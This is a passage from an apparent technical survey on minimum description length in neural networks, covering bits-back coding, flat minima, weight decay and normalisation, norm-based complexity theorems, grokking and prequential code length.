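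For example, suppose P has a standard deviation of 0.1, Q has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the precision is 0.001. Sending the weight takes 8.87 bits on average, but the receiver gets back 7.69 bits of the other message. The net cost is 1.18 bits. A finer precision adds equally to both figures, so it does not affect the net cost, which is the average of log₂(Q/P) over values drawn from Q. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If Q has mean μ, and σ_Q and σ_P are the two standard deviations, it equals

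log₂(σ_P/σ_Q) + (σ_Q² + μ² − σ_P²)/(2σ_P² ln 2) bits.

The table shows the net cost in bits for σ_P = 0.1.

| Standard deviation of Q | Mean 0 | Mean 0.1 | Mean 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

Weight decay moves a weight left in this table, and tolerating more noise moves it down. For a weight of 0.1, going from the finest to the coarsest precision shortens the description by 5.9 bits, while shrinking the weight to zero shortens it by only 0.7 bits. A weight whose Q equals P takes zero bits to describe because it carries no information from the data.

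Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit the idea of bits-back coding to Wallace in 1990. They point out that the same total is the cost function of variational inference, a standard approximation to Bayesian learning. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later made this cost function usable for most kinds of network.

Code length can correctly rank classifiers that accuracy alone would rank the wrong way round. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained small classifiers on a language model's word representations to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag chosen at random for each distinct word. On one layer's representations, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%. But the total code, including the bits needed to describe the classifier,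 was 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for the parts of speech.

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. They measured error relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1. The network scored 0.967 with no penalty, 0.317 with ordinary weight decay and 0.286 with noisy weights. The improvement over weight decay is small. Weight decay and linear regression with an L2 penalty both reached 0.291 when Hinton and van Camp chose the penalty strength using the test data, which they admitted was cheating. The noisy-weight method also used a more flexible prior, a mixture of five Gaussians, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of variable precision.

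The network with the shortest code in the experiment had learned almost nothing. All its weights were equal except the output bias, and its relative error was about 1. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for either MDL or their way of describing the weights. To avoid that solution, they started training with the penalty for describing the weights at 5% of its full value and gradually raised it to 100%. The network that scored 0.286 therefore did not have the shortest description, even under their own code.

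### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the necessary precision more directly in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They looked for a box around the trained weights within which the training error stays below a chosen limit. If each weight can move by up to Δw in either direction, specifying a point in the box takes −Σ log₂ Δw bits, plus a constant. A minimum with a large box is called flat, and it takes fewer bits to describe because the sender can round the weights more coarsely.

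The width of the box depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, moving one weight by Δ raises the loss by about ½hΔ², where h is the curvature in that direction. If the loss may rise by at most ε, Δ can be as large as √(2ε/h). If the curvature is 100 times lower, the weight can be rounded 10 times more coarsely, which saves 3.3 bits.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into a penalty and found that it outperformed weight decay at predicting the German stock index. In a memory task, the penalty drove most output weights to zero, much as weight decay does, but it also produced large negative weights that switched off an unneeded hidden unit. Once a unit is off, its other weights hardly affect the output and need almost no precision, so large weights can shorten the description even though weight decay penalises them.

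Flatness is an imperfect measure of description length because the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU unit from the first section changes the size of the box but not the function. If the unit has 100 incoming weights, counting the bias, and one outgoing weight, the rescaled network tolerates errors ten times larger in each incoming weight and ten times smaller in the outgoing weight. The box formula then gives a description about 329 bits shorter. Hinton and van Camp's description length also depends on scale, but it at least adds bits for the larger incoming weights.

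Weight decay seems to make minima flatter in some networks. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the steepest direction. Sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where gradient descent begins to oscillate. Weight decay slowed this rise in all the networks they tested. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and a decay coefficient of 0.02, sharpness settled at about 80 instead of the expected 99.98. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations. By the formula above, lowering the curvature from 100 to 80 saves only about 0.16 bits in that direction. The total saving could be much larger if the curvature also fell in many other directions, but sharpness does not measure those.

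### L2 penalties and decoupled decay in Adam

The Gaussian code corresponds to an L2 penalty, which is no longer the same as weight decay under Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, λw. Suppose two weights are both 0.1, with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and let η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The L2 term then shrinks the first weight by 0.001% per step and the second by 0.1%. AdamW, the version of Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, uses decoupled weight decay, which is applied separately from the gradient step and shrinks both weights by 0.001% per step.

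*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* proves that no single L2 coefficient can reproduce decoupled decay when the optimiser rescales weights by different amounts. If the scaling factors sᵢ stayed fixed during training, decoupled decay would be equivalent to penalising sᵢwᵢ² for each weight. The code would then use narrower Gaussians for weights with larger gradients.

Decoupled weight decay can remove the preference for strong directions that ridge regression and early stopping share. In the linear model, if each of Adam's scaling factors equalled the curvature of its direction, decoupled decay would shrink every direction by the same fraction, so it would suppress noise in weak directions no more than signal in strong ones. This is only a limiting case, because Adam's factors are not curvatures and change at every step.

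An L2 penalty inside Adam stays closer to the Gaussian code, because Adam changes the path to the minimum of the penalised loss but not its location. Yet decoupled decay works better in practice, and in Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments it lowered test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. They cite a Bayesian justification by Aitchison, but it concerns how the best value of each weight changes during training, not how to encode the final weights.

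### Layers in which the scale of the weights does not matter

Normalisation, which many networks use, is a more serious problem for the Gaussian interpretation. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of a unit's input over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by ten multiplies both the input and its standard deviation by ten, so the normalised input stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty on such weights does not make the function simpler, since the weights can shrink without changing it.

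Shrinking the weights does not necessarily shorten their description either. After halving the length of a weight vector, the sender must also halve δ to specify its direction equally well, which adds one bit per weight. If δ scales with the weights in this way and σ is fixed, the Gaussian code is shortest when the root-mean-square weight equals σ, and shrinking the weights further lengthens it.

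Decay does change the speed of learning. Because the loss does not depend on the length of the weight vector, its gradient is perpendicular to that vector, and each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. Doubling the length halves the gradient, and it also halves the angle through which a step of a given size turns the vector. The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the effective rate falls towards zero.

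With weight decay, the growth and shrinkage of the weights eventually balance. Let g be the size of the gradient when the weight vector has length 1. Each gradient step adds about η²g²/‖w‖² to the squared length, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting these equal gives an effective learning rate of √(2ηλ)/g, and the weight vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. In the long run, doubling λ has the same effect as doubling η, and in van Laarhoven's experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the best learning rate was indeed inversely proportional to λ. (Van Laarhoven gives the effective rate as √(η/λ), apparently a mistake, because the paper's own formula for the weights leads to √(ηλ).)

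*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) explains that this balance brings all normalised layers to the same ratio of gradient size to weight size, √(2λ/η), so one learning rate can suit them all. But the ratio rises when a schedule lowers the learning rate η towards the end of training. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that AdamC, an optimiser with a corrected form of decay, keeps weights and gradients more stable than AdamW does.

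Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested whether the effective learning rate explains the benefit of decay. They trained image networks in which every layer except the last used batch normalisation. Most of the improvement came from decay in the normalised layers, while decay in the last layer, the only place where it could restrict the function, made little difference. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each normalised layer's weights to the length they had in a network with decay. Rescaling does not immediately change the predictions, but it gives later updates the same effective learning rate as in the network with decay. This closed almost the entire gap in test accuracy between the two networks, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

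The accuracy figures also fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 with SGD and no data augmentation, decay raised the accuracy of ResNet32, a standard image network, by 4.5 percentage points with batch normalisation and 1.2 points without it. For VGG16, the gains were 1.9 points with batch normalisation and 1.7 without. Decay therefore helped at least as much with batch normalisation, where it could not restrict the function, as without it, where it could.

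More recent papers support this. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) finds that stronger decay acts much like a higher learning rate when separately trained normalised networks are merged into one model. In *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay shrank normalised layers much more than the output layer, where the size of the weights does affect the predictions. The Gaussian interpretation is still common. Glowacki's *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) describes weight decay as a Gaussian prior that favours simpler functions, even though the paper's own network is a transformer with layer normalisation.

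Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay also works through mechanisms other than the effective learning rate under K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of curvature. With one version of K-FAC, decay in a linear network is equivalent to penalising how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs, so it favours smoother functions. Without batch normalisation, decay raised the accuracy of VGG16 from 83.9% to 89.8% under this optimiser.

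Decay might still shorten the description of normalised layers indirectly. A higher effective learning rate makes training noisier, and noisy training may favour solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. The weights of such solutions can be stored less precisely, so they would take fewer bits to describe under Hinton and van Camp's code. But Zhang and colleagues measured test accuracy, not code length, so their experiments do not test this explanation.

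## Does a small weight norm mean a short program?

Under the Gaussian code, a small weight can still take many bits to describe if it has many digits. Musat rules this out by allowing only weights that are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For one family of networks with such weights, the smallest weight norm a network needs to compute a function depends almost entirely on the function's Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

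The networks are looped transformers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of symbols in layers. In each layer the positions first exchange information and then pass through a small network. A looped transformer applies the same layer again and again. Musat's version also adds a blank position to the sequence after every pass, so it has unlimited time and memory, like an idealised computer. As K grows, the smallest possible sum of squared weights approaches

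‖θ‖²/δ² ≈ K / log₂ K,

in the sense that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Dividing by δ² expresses the sum in units of the smallest nonzero weight. For K = 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K is about 19.9, so the formula gives about 50,000 units.

### From network to program and back

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least one unit to the squared norm, so a network with a squared norm of N units has at most N nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so they can be removed, which leaves each weight matrix with at most about N rows and N columns. A program can describe the network by listing its nonzero weights. Each weight's column takes log₂ N bits to specify, and the rows and values add a constant number of bits per unit of squared norm. The total is about N log₂ N bits, plus a fixed-size simulator that runs the network.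 K cannot be larger than this total, so N cannot be much smaller than K/log₂ K.

The other half stores a program in a network. Each weight has only a fixed number of possible values, so the values can't hold much, but the pattern of zero and nonzero weights can. A b × b matrix in which k entries equal δ and the rest are zero has at least (b²/k)^k possible patterns, enough to store k log₂(b²/k) bits. For example, 1,000 nonzero weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can store almost 10,000 bits, or about 10 bits per nonzero weight. Musat's network moves a row pointer and a column pointer through the matrix, reads one entry per pass and copies the program into its sequence. It then runs the program by simulating a general-purpose computer, which requires a fixed number of weights.

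The formula becomes accurate very slowly as programs get longer. Musat's construction stores a program of 1,000,000 bits in a matrix with about 2,500 rows and 375,000 nonzero weights, so 50,000 units is only the leading term. The pointers also need about nine weights of size 1 for each row. If δ = 0.01, each of these weights counts as 10,000 units, and at this program length they add far more units than the stored program does.

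The same formula holds for an L1 penalty (on the absolute values of the weights) and for any higher power, with δ raised to that power. The weights that store the program all equal δ, so each adds the same amount to the penalty, whatever the power, and the norm in this setting counts the nonzero weights.

### What the theorem leaves out

Musat's result concerns the smallest norm that exists, and training may never find it. Even if training reaches the global optimum, the penalty must have the right strength. A unit of norm can hold about log₂ K bits, so each unit has to add about log₂ C bits to the loss, where C is the length of the best two-part code for the data. With that coefficient, the network that minimises the total loss compresses the data as well as the ideal Occam learner, in the limit of complex tasks. Nobody can compute C, but a rough estimate would do, because doubling C from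 1,000,000 bits raises the coefficient only from 19.9 to 20.9 bits per unit.

The equivalence also doesn't seem to extend to priors. An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, but random weights drawn from such a prior may not usually compute functions with short programs. Musat considers networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost every network fails to produce any output. Musat calls this a partial result, and it doesn't settle whether the large-norm networks in the first case favour short programs in some other way.

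### Circuits instead of programs

Ordinary networks have a fixed number of layers, so they cannot run a loop for as long as a program needs. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) instead compares ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A short program can need a large circuit, because one line of code can repeat a step a million times, while a circuit without loops needs new gates for each repetition.

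Jacot's measure of complexity is a weighted L1 norm. In its simplest form it is

R = Σ |wᵢ| gᵢ,

where gᵢ is how strongly the output responds to a small change in weight wᵢ. Unlike the L2 norm, R stays the same under the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU unit from the first section, because the larger weights then have proportionally less influence.

Pruning connects R to circuit size. Suppose we delete connections at random, keeping those with a large |wᵢ|gᵢ more often, and enlarge the remaining weights to compensate. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within an error of ε, however large the original network was. A circuit can then simulate the pruned network. In the other direction, Jacot builds a ResNet with low complexity from a small circuit. The full proof needs a more complicated version of R and some smoothness. It covers functions that are hard to approximate, for which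 halving the error can take a circuit more than four times as large.

The bounds in the two directions don't quite match, so translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising R guarantees only a circuit with about 1,000,000 gates, ignoring constants. Jacot's theorem applies to a more familiar architecture than Musat's, but it gives a looser bound and does not cover the L2 norm that weight decay reduces.

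### Penalties that abandon an exact solution

Abudy and colleagues tested whether a penalty keeps a simple solution that is already available. They used six tasks in which a network predicts the next symbol of a string:

- some number of a's followed by the same number of b's
- the same with an equal number of c's at the end
- balanced parentheses
- balanced parentheses and square brackets
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1))
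- a toy version of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

For each task, the researchers had a small recurrent network that predicted the true probabilities exactly or almost exactly. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. They placed this network among random ones in a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps those with the best scores. The score was the code length of the training data plus an MDL, L1 or L2 penalty. The MDL penalty was the number of bits needed to describe the network's units, connections and weights.

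The table shows the size of the winning networks in bits and how far their test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Exact network | MDL network | L2 network | Test gap, MDL | Test gap, L1 | Test gap, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 600 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 602 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Parentheses | 113 | 113 | 1,140 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% |
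| Parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 | 2,248 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | 1,200 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 1,330 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% |

On every task, the L2 penalty led to a larger network that fitted the training strings better than the exact network did, but the test strings worse. To check whether this happened only because the search could add units, Abudy and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed structure, so that only the weights and biases could change. On the first three tasks, the gaps with L1 and L2 shrank to 1.2% or less. On toy English, the gap was still 39.3% with L2 and 12.7% with L1, compared with 0.8% with MDL.

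The comparison somewhat favours MDL because some of the exact networks came from earlier searches with an MDL objective, so they were likely to score well on it. But Abudy and colleagues built the networks for nested sums and toy English by hand, and in those cases the MDL search shortened the description by more than half with little or no loss of accuracy. Each experiment used a single random seed.

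Gradient descent could not be used with the MDL penalty, because the penalty's code length changes in jumps. In the gradient descent runs described in the previous section, the test gaps on the first three tasks were larger with an L2 penalty (0.3%, 2.1% and 4.4%) than with no penalty (0.2%, 0.1% and 1.0%). The L2 runs all used a coefficient of 1, which was probably too strong.

### How both results can be true

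The two results differ mainly in precision. Abudy and colleagues allow weights to be any fraction, so a network can store information in the later digits of a small weight, and an L2 penalty hardly discourages this. Musat's fixed step makes it impossible. On a grid with a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.1 adds 1 to the squared norm, measured in grid steps, and a weight of 0.02234 is not available. Allowing 0.02234 requires a step of 0.00002, and on that grid this weight alone adds about 1.25 million. A squared norm that large is compatible with over a million nonzero weights, so we can infer very little from it about the length of the program.

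Real training is closer to Abudy and colleagues' setting in this respect. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which are closer together near zero, so weight decay can shrink a weight a thousandfold without removing any of its digits.

The results also differ in scale and in the strength of the penalty. Musat's theorem concerns the limit of very long programs, and its leading term is inaccurate even at a million bits, whereas the exact networks take between 113 and 967 bits. Musat assumes a penalty that matches the complexity of the task, but Abudy and colleagues did not match theirs to the task.

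### A better objective that optimisers fail to minimise

If the L2 norm is a poor measure of description length, one could train with a better measure. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee from the first section, optimal compression up to a constant, also holds for some transformer codes as the network grows. Their proof sets a transformer's weights so that it runs a program stored in extra input vectors, and gives those weights a code about as long as the program.

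They also designed a version that gradient descent can minimise. It replaces the Gaussian code's single Gaussian with a mixture of several, whose centres and widths can change during training. Weights that cluster tightly around a few shared values then take few bits to describe, even if the values are large.

Shaw and colleagues tried this on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They first set the weights by hand to compute parity. Describing these weights took about 870 bits, and the network was right on every test sequence longer than those in training. When training started from random weights with the same objective, the description took 2.8 million bits. This network fitted all the training data but was right on only 60.4% of the longer sequences, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

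The objective strongly favoured the simple solution, but the optimiser failed to find it. Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause in a smaller network, where the Gaussians had merged into a single peak, so the code no longer favoured weights clustered around several values. Musat's theorem has the same limitation, because an optimiser that starts from random weights may never get near the network with the smallest norm.

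### Grokking

In grokking, weight decay seems to lead a network from a complicated solution to a simple one. The network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples. Thousands of steps later, its test accuracy rises sharply. The standard example is modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder of a + b after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. If 20% of them are training data, a table of their answers takes about 17,400 bits, while a program for the rule is only one line long.

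*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with a small decay coefficient λ has two phases. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach a solution that fits the data. At about time 1/λ, they begin to drift through the set of such solutions towards a smaller norm. The proof covers gradient flow and assumes that the weights would stay bounded without decay, which excludes classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly.

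An earlier paper by Musat, *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), illustrates the drift with a three-weight model that should learn to add three numbers. Its only training example has inputs 1, 1 and 1 and the answer 3, so any weights that sum to 3 fit it. Suppose the weights start at (2, 0, −0.5). Gradient descent raises all three equally and quickly reaches (2.5, 0.5, 0), which fits the example but gives 3.5 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3 instead of 6. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights towards (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, and the error on new inputs disappears.

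Weight decay works here only because the smallest solution happens to be the right one. If the correct rule were "multiply the first number by 3", the right weights would be (3, 0, 0), and decay would move the model away from them. Boursier and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the drift must lower the test loss.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how the description length of small transformers changes during training. They rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with lower-rank approximations, as coarsely as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. Then they compressed the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor. The compressed size rose as the networks memorised the data and fell as they began to generalise. Without regularisation, the compressed size stayed high and the networks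 never generalised.

When DeMoss and colleagues only rounded the weights, they could not see the rise and fall in compressed size for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. It appeared once they also lowered the rank of the weight matrices. This fits the evidence that weight decay can remove components from a network but does little to reduce the precision of its weights. Networks trained with weight decay, noisy weights and a penalty on rank compressed to a smaller size than networks trained with weight decay alone.

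Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tracked the rank more closely in 29 one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97. All 29 fitted the training data within 250 steps but reached 95% test accuracy only after 6,500 to 21,000. From step 4,000 onwards, the effective rank of one large weight matrix fell by about 60%, compared with only 15–23% in seven networks that memorised the data without generalising. At the end, about 13 directions of this 512 × 128 matrix were enough to keep the outputs within 10%. Describing a matrix of this size with rank 13 takes about 8,300 numbers instead of 65,536.

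Six of the seven networks that never generalised had weaker decay, with coefficients of 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 1. They may have needed more time. If the delay before generalising is inversely proportional to the coefficient, a network with a coefficient of 0.3 would generalise somewhere between 22,000 and 70,000 steps, but training stopped at 25,000.

Compression could accompany generalisation without causing it. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by limiting matrix rank from the start of training. A limit of 32 on the large matrix barely changed when networks generalised, while limits of 24 and 16 delayed generalisation. Limits on the embedding, the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors, stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising. They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. However, a rank limit restricts what the network can represent without favouring simpler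 solutions among those that remain. Pressure from weight decay could still produce both the compression and the generalisation.

Decay is not always necessary, either. Mehendale and Chopra used squared error to train a network without attention, and it reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps with no decay and 13,400 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.1. Boursier and colleagues knew of no regression task in which grokking occurs without decay. Squared error is the usual loss for regression, but the task in this experiment was still to pick one of 97 answers. The network's effective rank fell late in training, by 15% without decay but only 0.5% with it, so here decay worked against the compression.

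In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) found a much larger effect of decay on two other tasks, tracking how deeply parentheses are nested and translating commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Networks grokked in every run with decay and in none without it. Xu then took a network that had already learned the parentheses task and continued training it without decay. It ended with a test accuracy of 97.3% and a norm of 40.4, compared with 98.2% and 15.3 when decay continued. The sum of squared weights was seven times larger for nearly the same behaviour. A trained network's norm can therefore be far above the smallest norm for its function, and Musat's theorem is about that smallest norm.

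A falling weight norm is still a common sign that a network is moving from memorising to generalising. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a delay between the two, and in all 14 the norm was lower at the end of the delay than at the start.

The simplification can also continue after the network has learned to generalise. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, 63% of the sharp fall in effective rank came after test accuracy had reached 95%. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports a lag of about 20,000 steps between generalisation and the fall in rank, although the effect of weight decay varied with the architecture and training set-up. Stopping as soon as validation accuracy levels off can therefore leave an accurate network that takes more bits to describe than it would after further training.

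## How does sequential code length measure a learner's bias towards simplicity?

Sequential code length, which the literature usually calls prequential code length, is the number of bits a learner needs to encode a dataset while it is still learning from it. A learner is a whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as the decay coefficient and the stopping rule. The code length is small if the learner predicts well after only a few examples. The description lengths in the previous sections all depend on how the sender encodes the weights, so a Gaussian code, a mixture of Gaussians and a file compressor give different totals for the same network. Sequential code length avoids this choice because the sender never encodes the weights.

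### The protocol

The sender has the inputs and the labels, while the receiver has only the inputs. Before they start, they agree on the learner, the order of the examples and a random seed. The seed is a number from which a computer generates all the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so two people with the same seed and the same data get the same network. They then go through the labels in order:

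1. The sender encodes the first label with equal probabilities for all classes, because no network has seen any data yet.
2. The receiver decodes it, and both of them train a network on that one example.
3. The sender encodes the second label with the probabilities that this network predicts, and the receiver uses an identical network to decode it.
4. Both retrain on the two examples, use the new network for the third label, and so on.

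The total for n labels is

L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the first i − 1 examples. At the end the receiver has every label and can train the sender's final network without having received a single weight. In practice, researchers just add up the bits and transmit nothing. The receiver does need a description of the learner, which Elmoznino and colleagues treat as negligible when the learner is a short program such as SGD (a later section returns to this).

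The network encodes each label before training on it, so memorising earlier labels does not help. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected number of bits for the next label equals the current network's expected loss on new data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) bases several proofs on this fact. A network that overfits the first hundred examples will make confident mistakes on the next hundred, and each label it gets wrong in this way takes many bits to encode.

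### Blocks, and the area under a learning curve

Retraining after every label would take 999 training runs for 1,000 labels. Most researchers therefore retrain at a few points only and encode a whole block of labels with the same network. With K classes and retraining after t₁, t₂, … labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p_tₛ(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁).

The first term covers the first block, which the sender encodes with equal probabilities. Suppose two learners encode 1,000 binary labels in four blocks, and the second learner is a regularised version of the first (the numbers are invented).

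| Labels | Trained on | Plain, bits per label | Plain, bits | Regularised, bits per label | Regularised, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.70 | 70 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.30 | 180 | 0.28 | 168 |
| Total | | | 450 | | 403 |

The regularised learner saves 47 bits, 35 of them on the first 400 labels. In the last block the two learners differ by only 0.02 bits per label, so an ordinary test at the end of training would hardly distinguish them.

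A block code is valid because the receiver can decode it, but it is usually longer than the label-by-label code. If the sender and receiver also retrained after 700 labels, the plain learner might encode the last 300 at 0.26 bits each instead of 0.30, saving 12 bits.

The code length is the area under the learning curve, which plots the bits per label against the number of examples already seen. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) divide this area with a horizontal line through the last point of the curve. They interpret the area below the line as the bits needed to encode the data when the receiver already has the final network, and the area between the line and the curve as the description length of the network.

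### Why fast learning means a short description

A small Bayesian learner makes it clear how bits spent on labels can amount to a description of a rule. Suppose it starts with 1,024 equally likely rules, and each binary label eliminates half of those that remain. The first ten labels take 1 bit each. After that only one rule is left, and the remaining labels take no bits at all. The total of 10 bits is exactly what it would take to name one rule out of 1,024. (Donoway and colleagues analyse a similar toy model.)

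If the learner assigns some rules a higher starting probability than others, the total code length becomes −log₂ of the true rule's starting probability. A rule with a starting probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with 1/4,096 takes 12. A learner biased towards simple rules therefore has a shorter code when the true rule is simple and a longer one when it is complicated.

The same holds approximately for classical statistical models. After i examples, the expected loss of a model with d parameters exceeds the best possible loss by about d/(2i), in natural-log units. Adding this up over n examples gives about (d/2) ln n, which is (d/2) log₂ n bits, or about 50 bits for 10 parameters and 1,000 examples. The first section gave the same formula for stating d parameters at an efficient precision, although here the sender never states them.

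Neural networks have no explicit list of starting probabilities, but we can still measure how quickly they learn. Marty and colleagues define simplicity by this speed, so a model is simple if the learner needs few examples to learn it. They note that a learner can have any amount of prior knowledge about the task, so the same rule can be simple for one learner and complicated for another.

*Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) gives an example in which networks with similar validation performance have different sequential code lengths. Each image combined three MNIST digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels, and the label was always the red digit. Networks that received only the red channel, red and green, or all three reached about the same validation performance after training on 100,000 images. But the red-only network's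 code was about 430 bits shorter than either of the others. The other two accumulated their extra length during roughly the first 2,000 images, while they were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

A smaller network does not always give a shorter code length. When Bornschein and colleagues narrowed an image network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, its predictions were worse than the wider network's throughout the sequence, even at the beginning, when there was little data.

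But sequential code length counts everything the learner has to learn, including things the researcher isn't interested in. For example, if a language model must answer in the form "The answer is X", the code length includes the bits it first uses to learn that wording. Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the bits for the answer itself.

### How well image networks compress their labels

Blier and Ollivier brought sequential codes to deep learning and compared them with other ways of including the model in the code length. The table gives their results in thousands of bits. The two rows marked "weights only" don't include the bits needed to encode the labels.

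| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, no model | 199 | 166 |
| Compressed network, weights only | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Random subspace, weights only | 9.28 | 92.8 |
| Variational (bits-back) | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Sequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Sequential, best stopping times | 4.05 | 34.9 |

The subspace code trains only 290 numbers for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, each of which moves all the weights along a fixed random direction. The variational code is the bits-back code from the section on weight decay, with a Gaussian distribution for each weight. (One of the paper's tables gives 22.2 instead of 24.1 for MNIST.)

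The sequential code for MNIST is about a sixth as long as the variational one. It averages 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 bits without a model. The network that produced it had eight convolutional layers and reached 99.5% test accuracy. So a large network can compress its training labels, even when the code length accounts for the model.

The size of the gap was unexpected, because the variational method trains the network to minimise its own code length. In theory, two-part, Bayesian and sequential codes should all approach the same length as the data grow, but the proof requires assumptions that deep networks do not satisfy. Blier and Ollivier call the gap an open problem and suggest several causes:

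- The optimiser may not find the best distribution over the weights.
- Even the best independent Gaussians may be a poor match for the true Bayesian posterior, and the sender pays for the mismatch in bits.
- The exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for these networks, may itself be longer than the sequential one.

They doubt that the Gaussian prior is to blame, since changing its width made little difference.

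The two codes also allow different networks. The variational code was shortest for small networks, and the best one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 67% of test images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the best network under the sequential code. The sequential code can use any training method that the receiver can repeat, including dropout, data augmentation and early stopping. It also doesn't need to encode the random starting weights, because the receiver can regenerate them from the seed, whereas the variational code describes every weight relative to a Gaussian centred on zero. That probably explains part of the gap, although Blier and Ollivier did not test it.

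Large networks have a disadvantage at the start of a sequence. On CIFAR-10, the best network began to predict better than chance after about 1,000 labels, but its earlier mistakes had used so many bits that its total code length stayed above that of the no-model code until about 5,000 labels. Blier and Ollivier reduced this problem by choosing a new stopping time for each block. The sender tries up to ten epochs (passes through the data), picks the number that encodes the next block in the fewest bits, and sends that number to the receiver.

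Sending the chosen stopping times for all the blocks takes about 45 bits. They shortened the code by 10,400 bits (23%) on CIFAR-10, but by only about 50 bits on MNIST. This is direct evidence that stopping at the right time can shorten the code, but the sender chose each time with hindsight, and a rule based on validation examples would save less.

### Separating the model from the data

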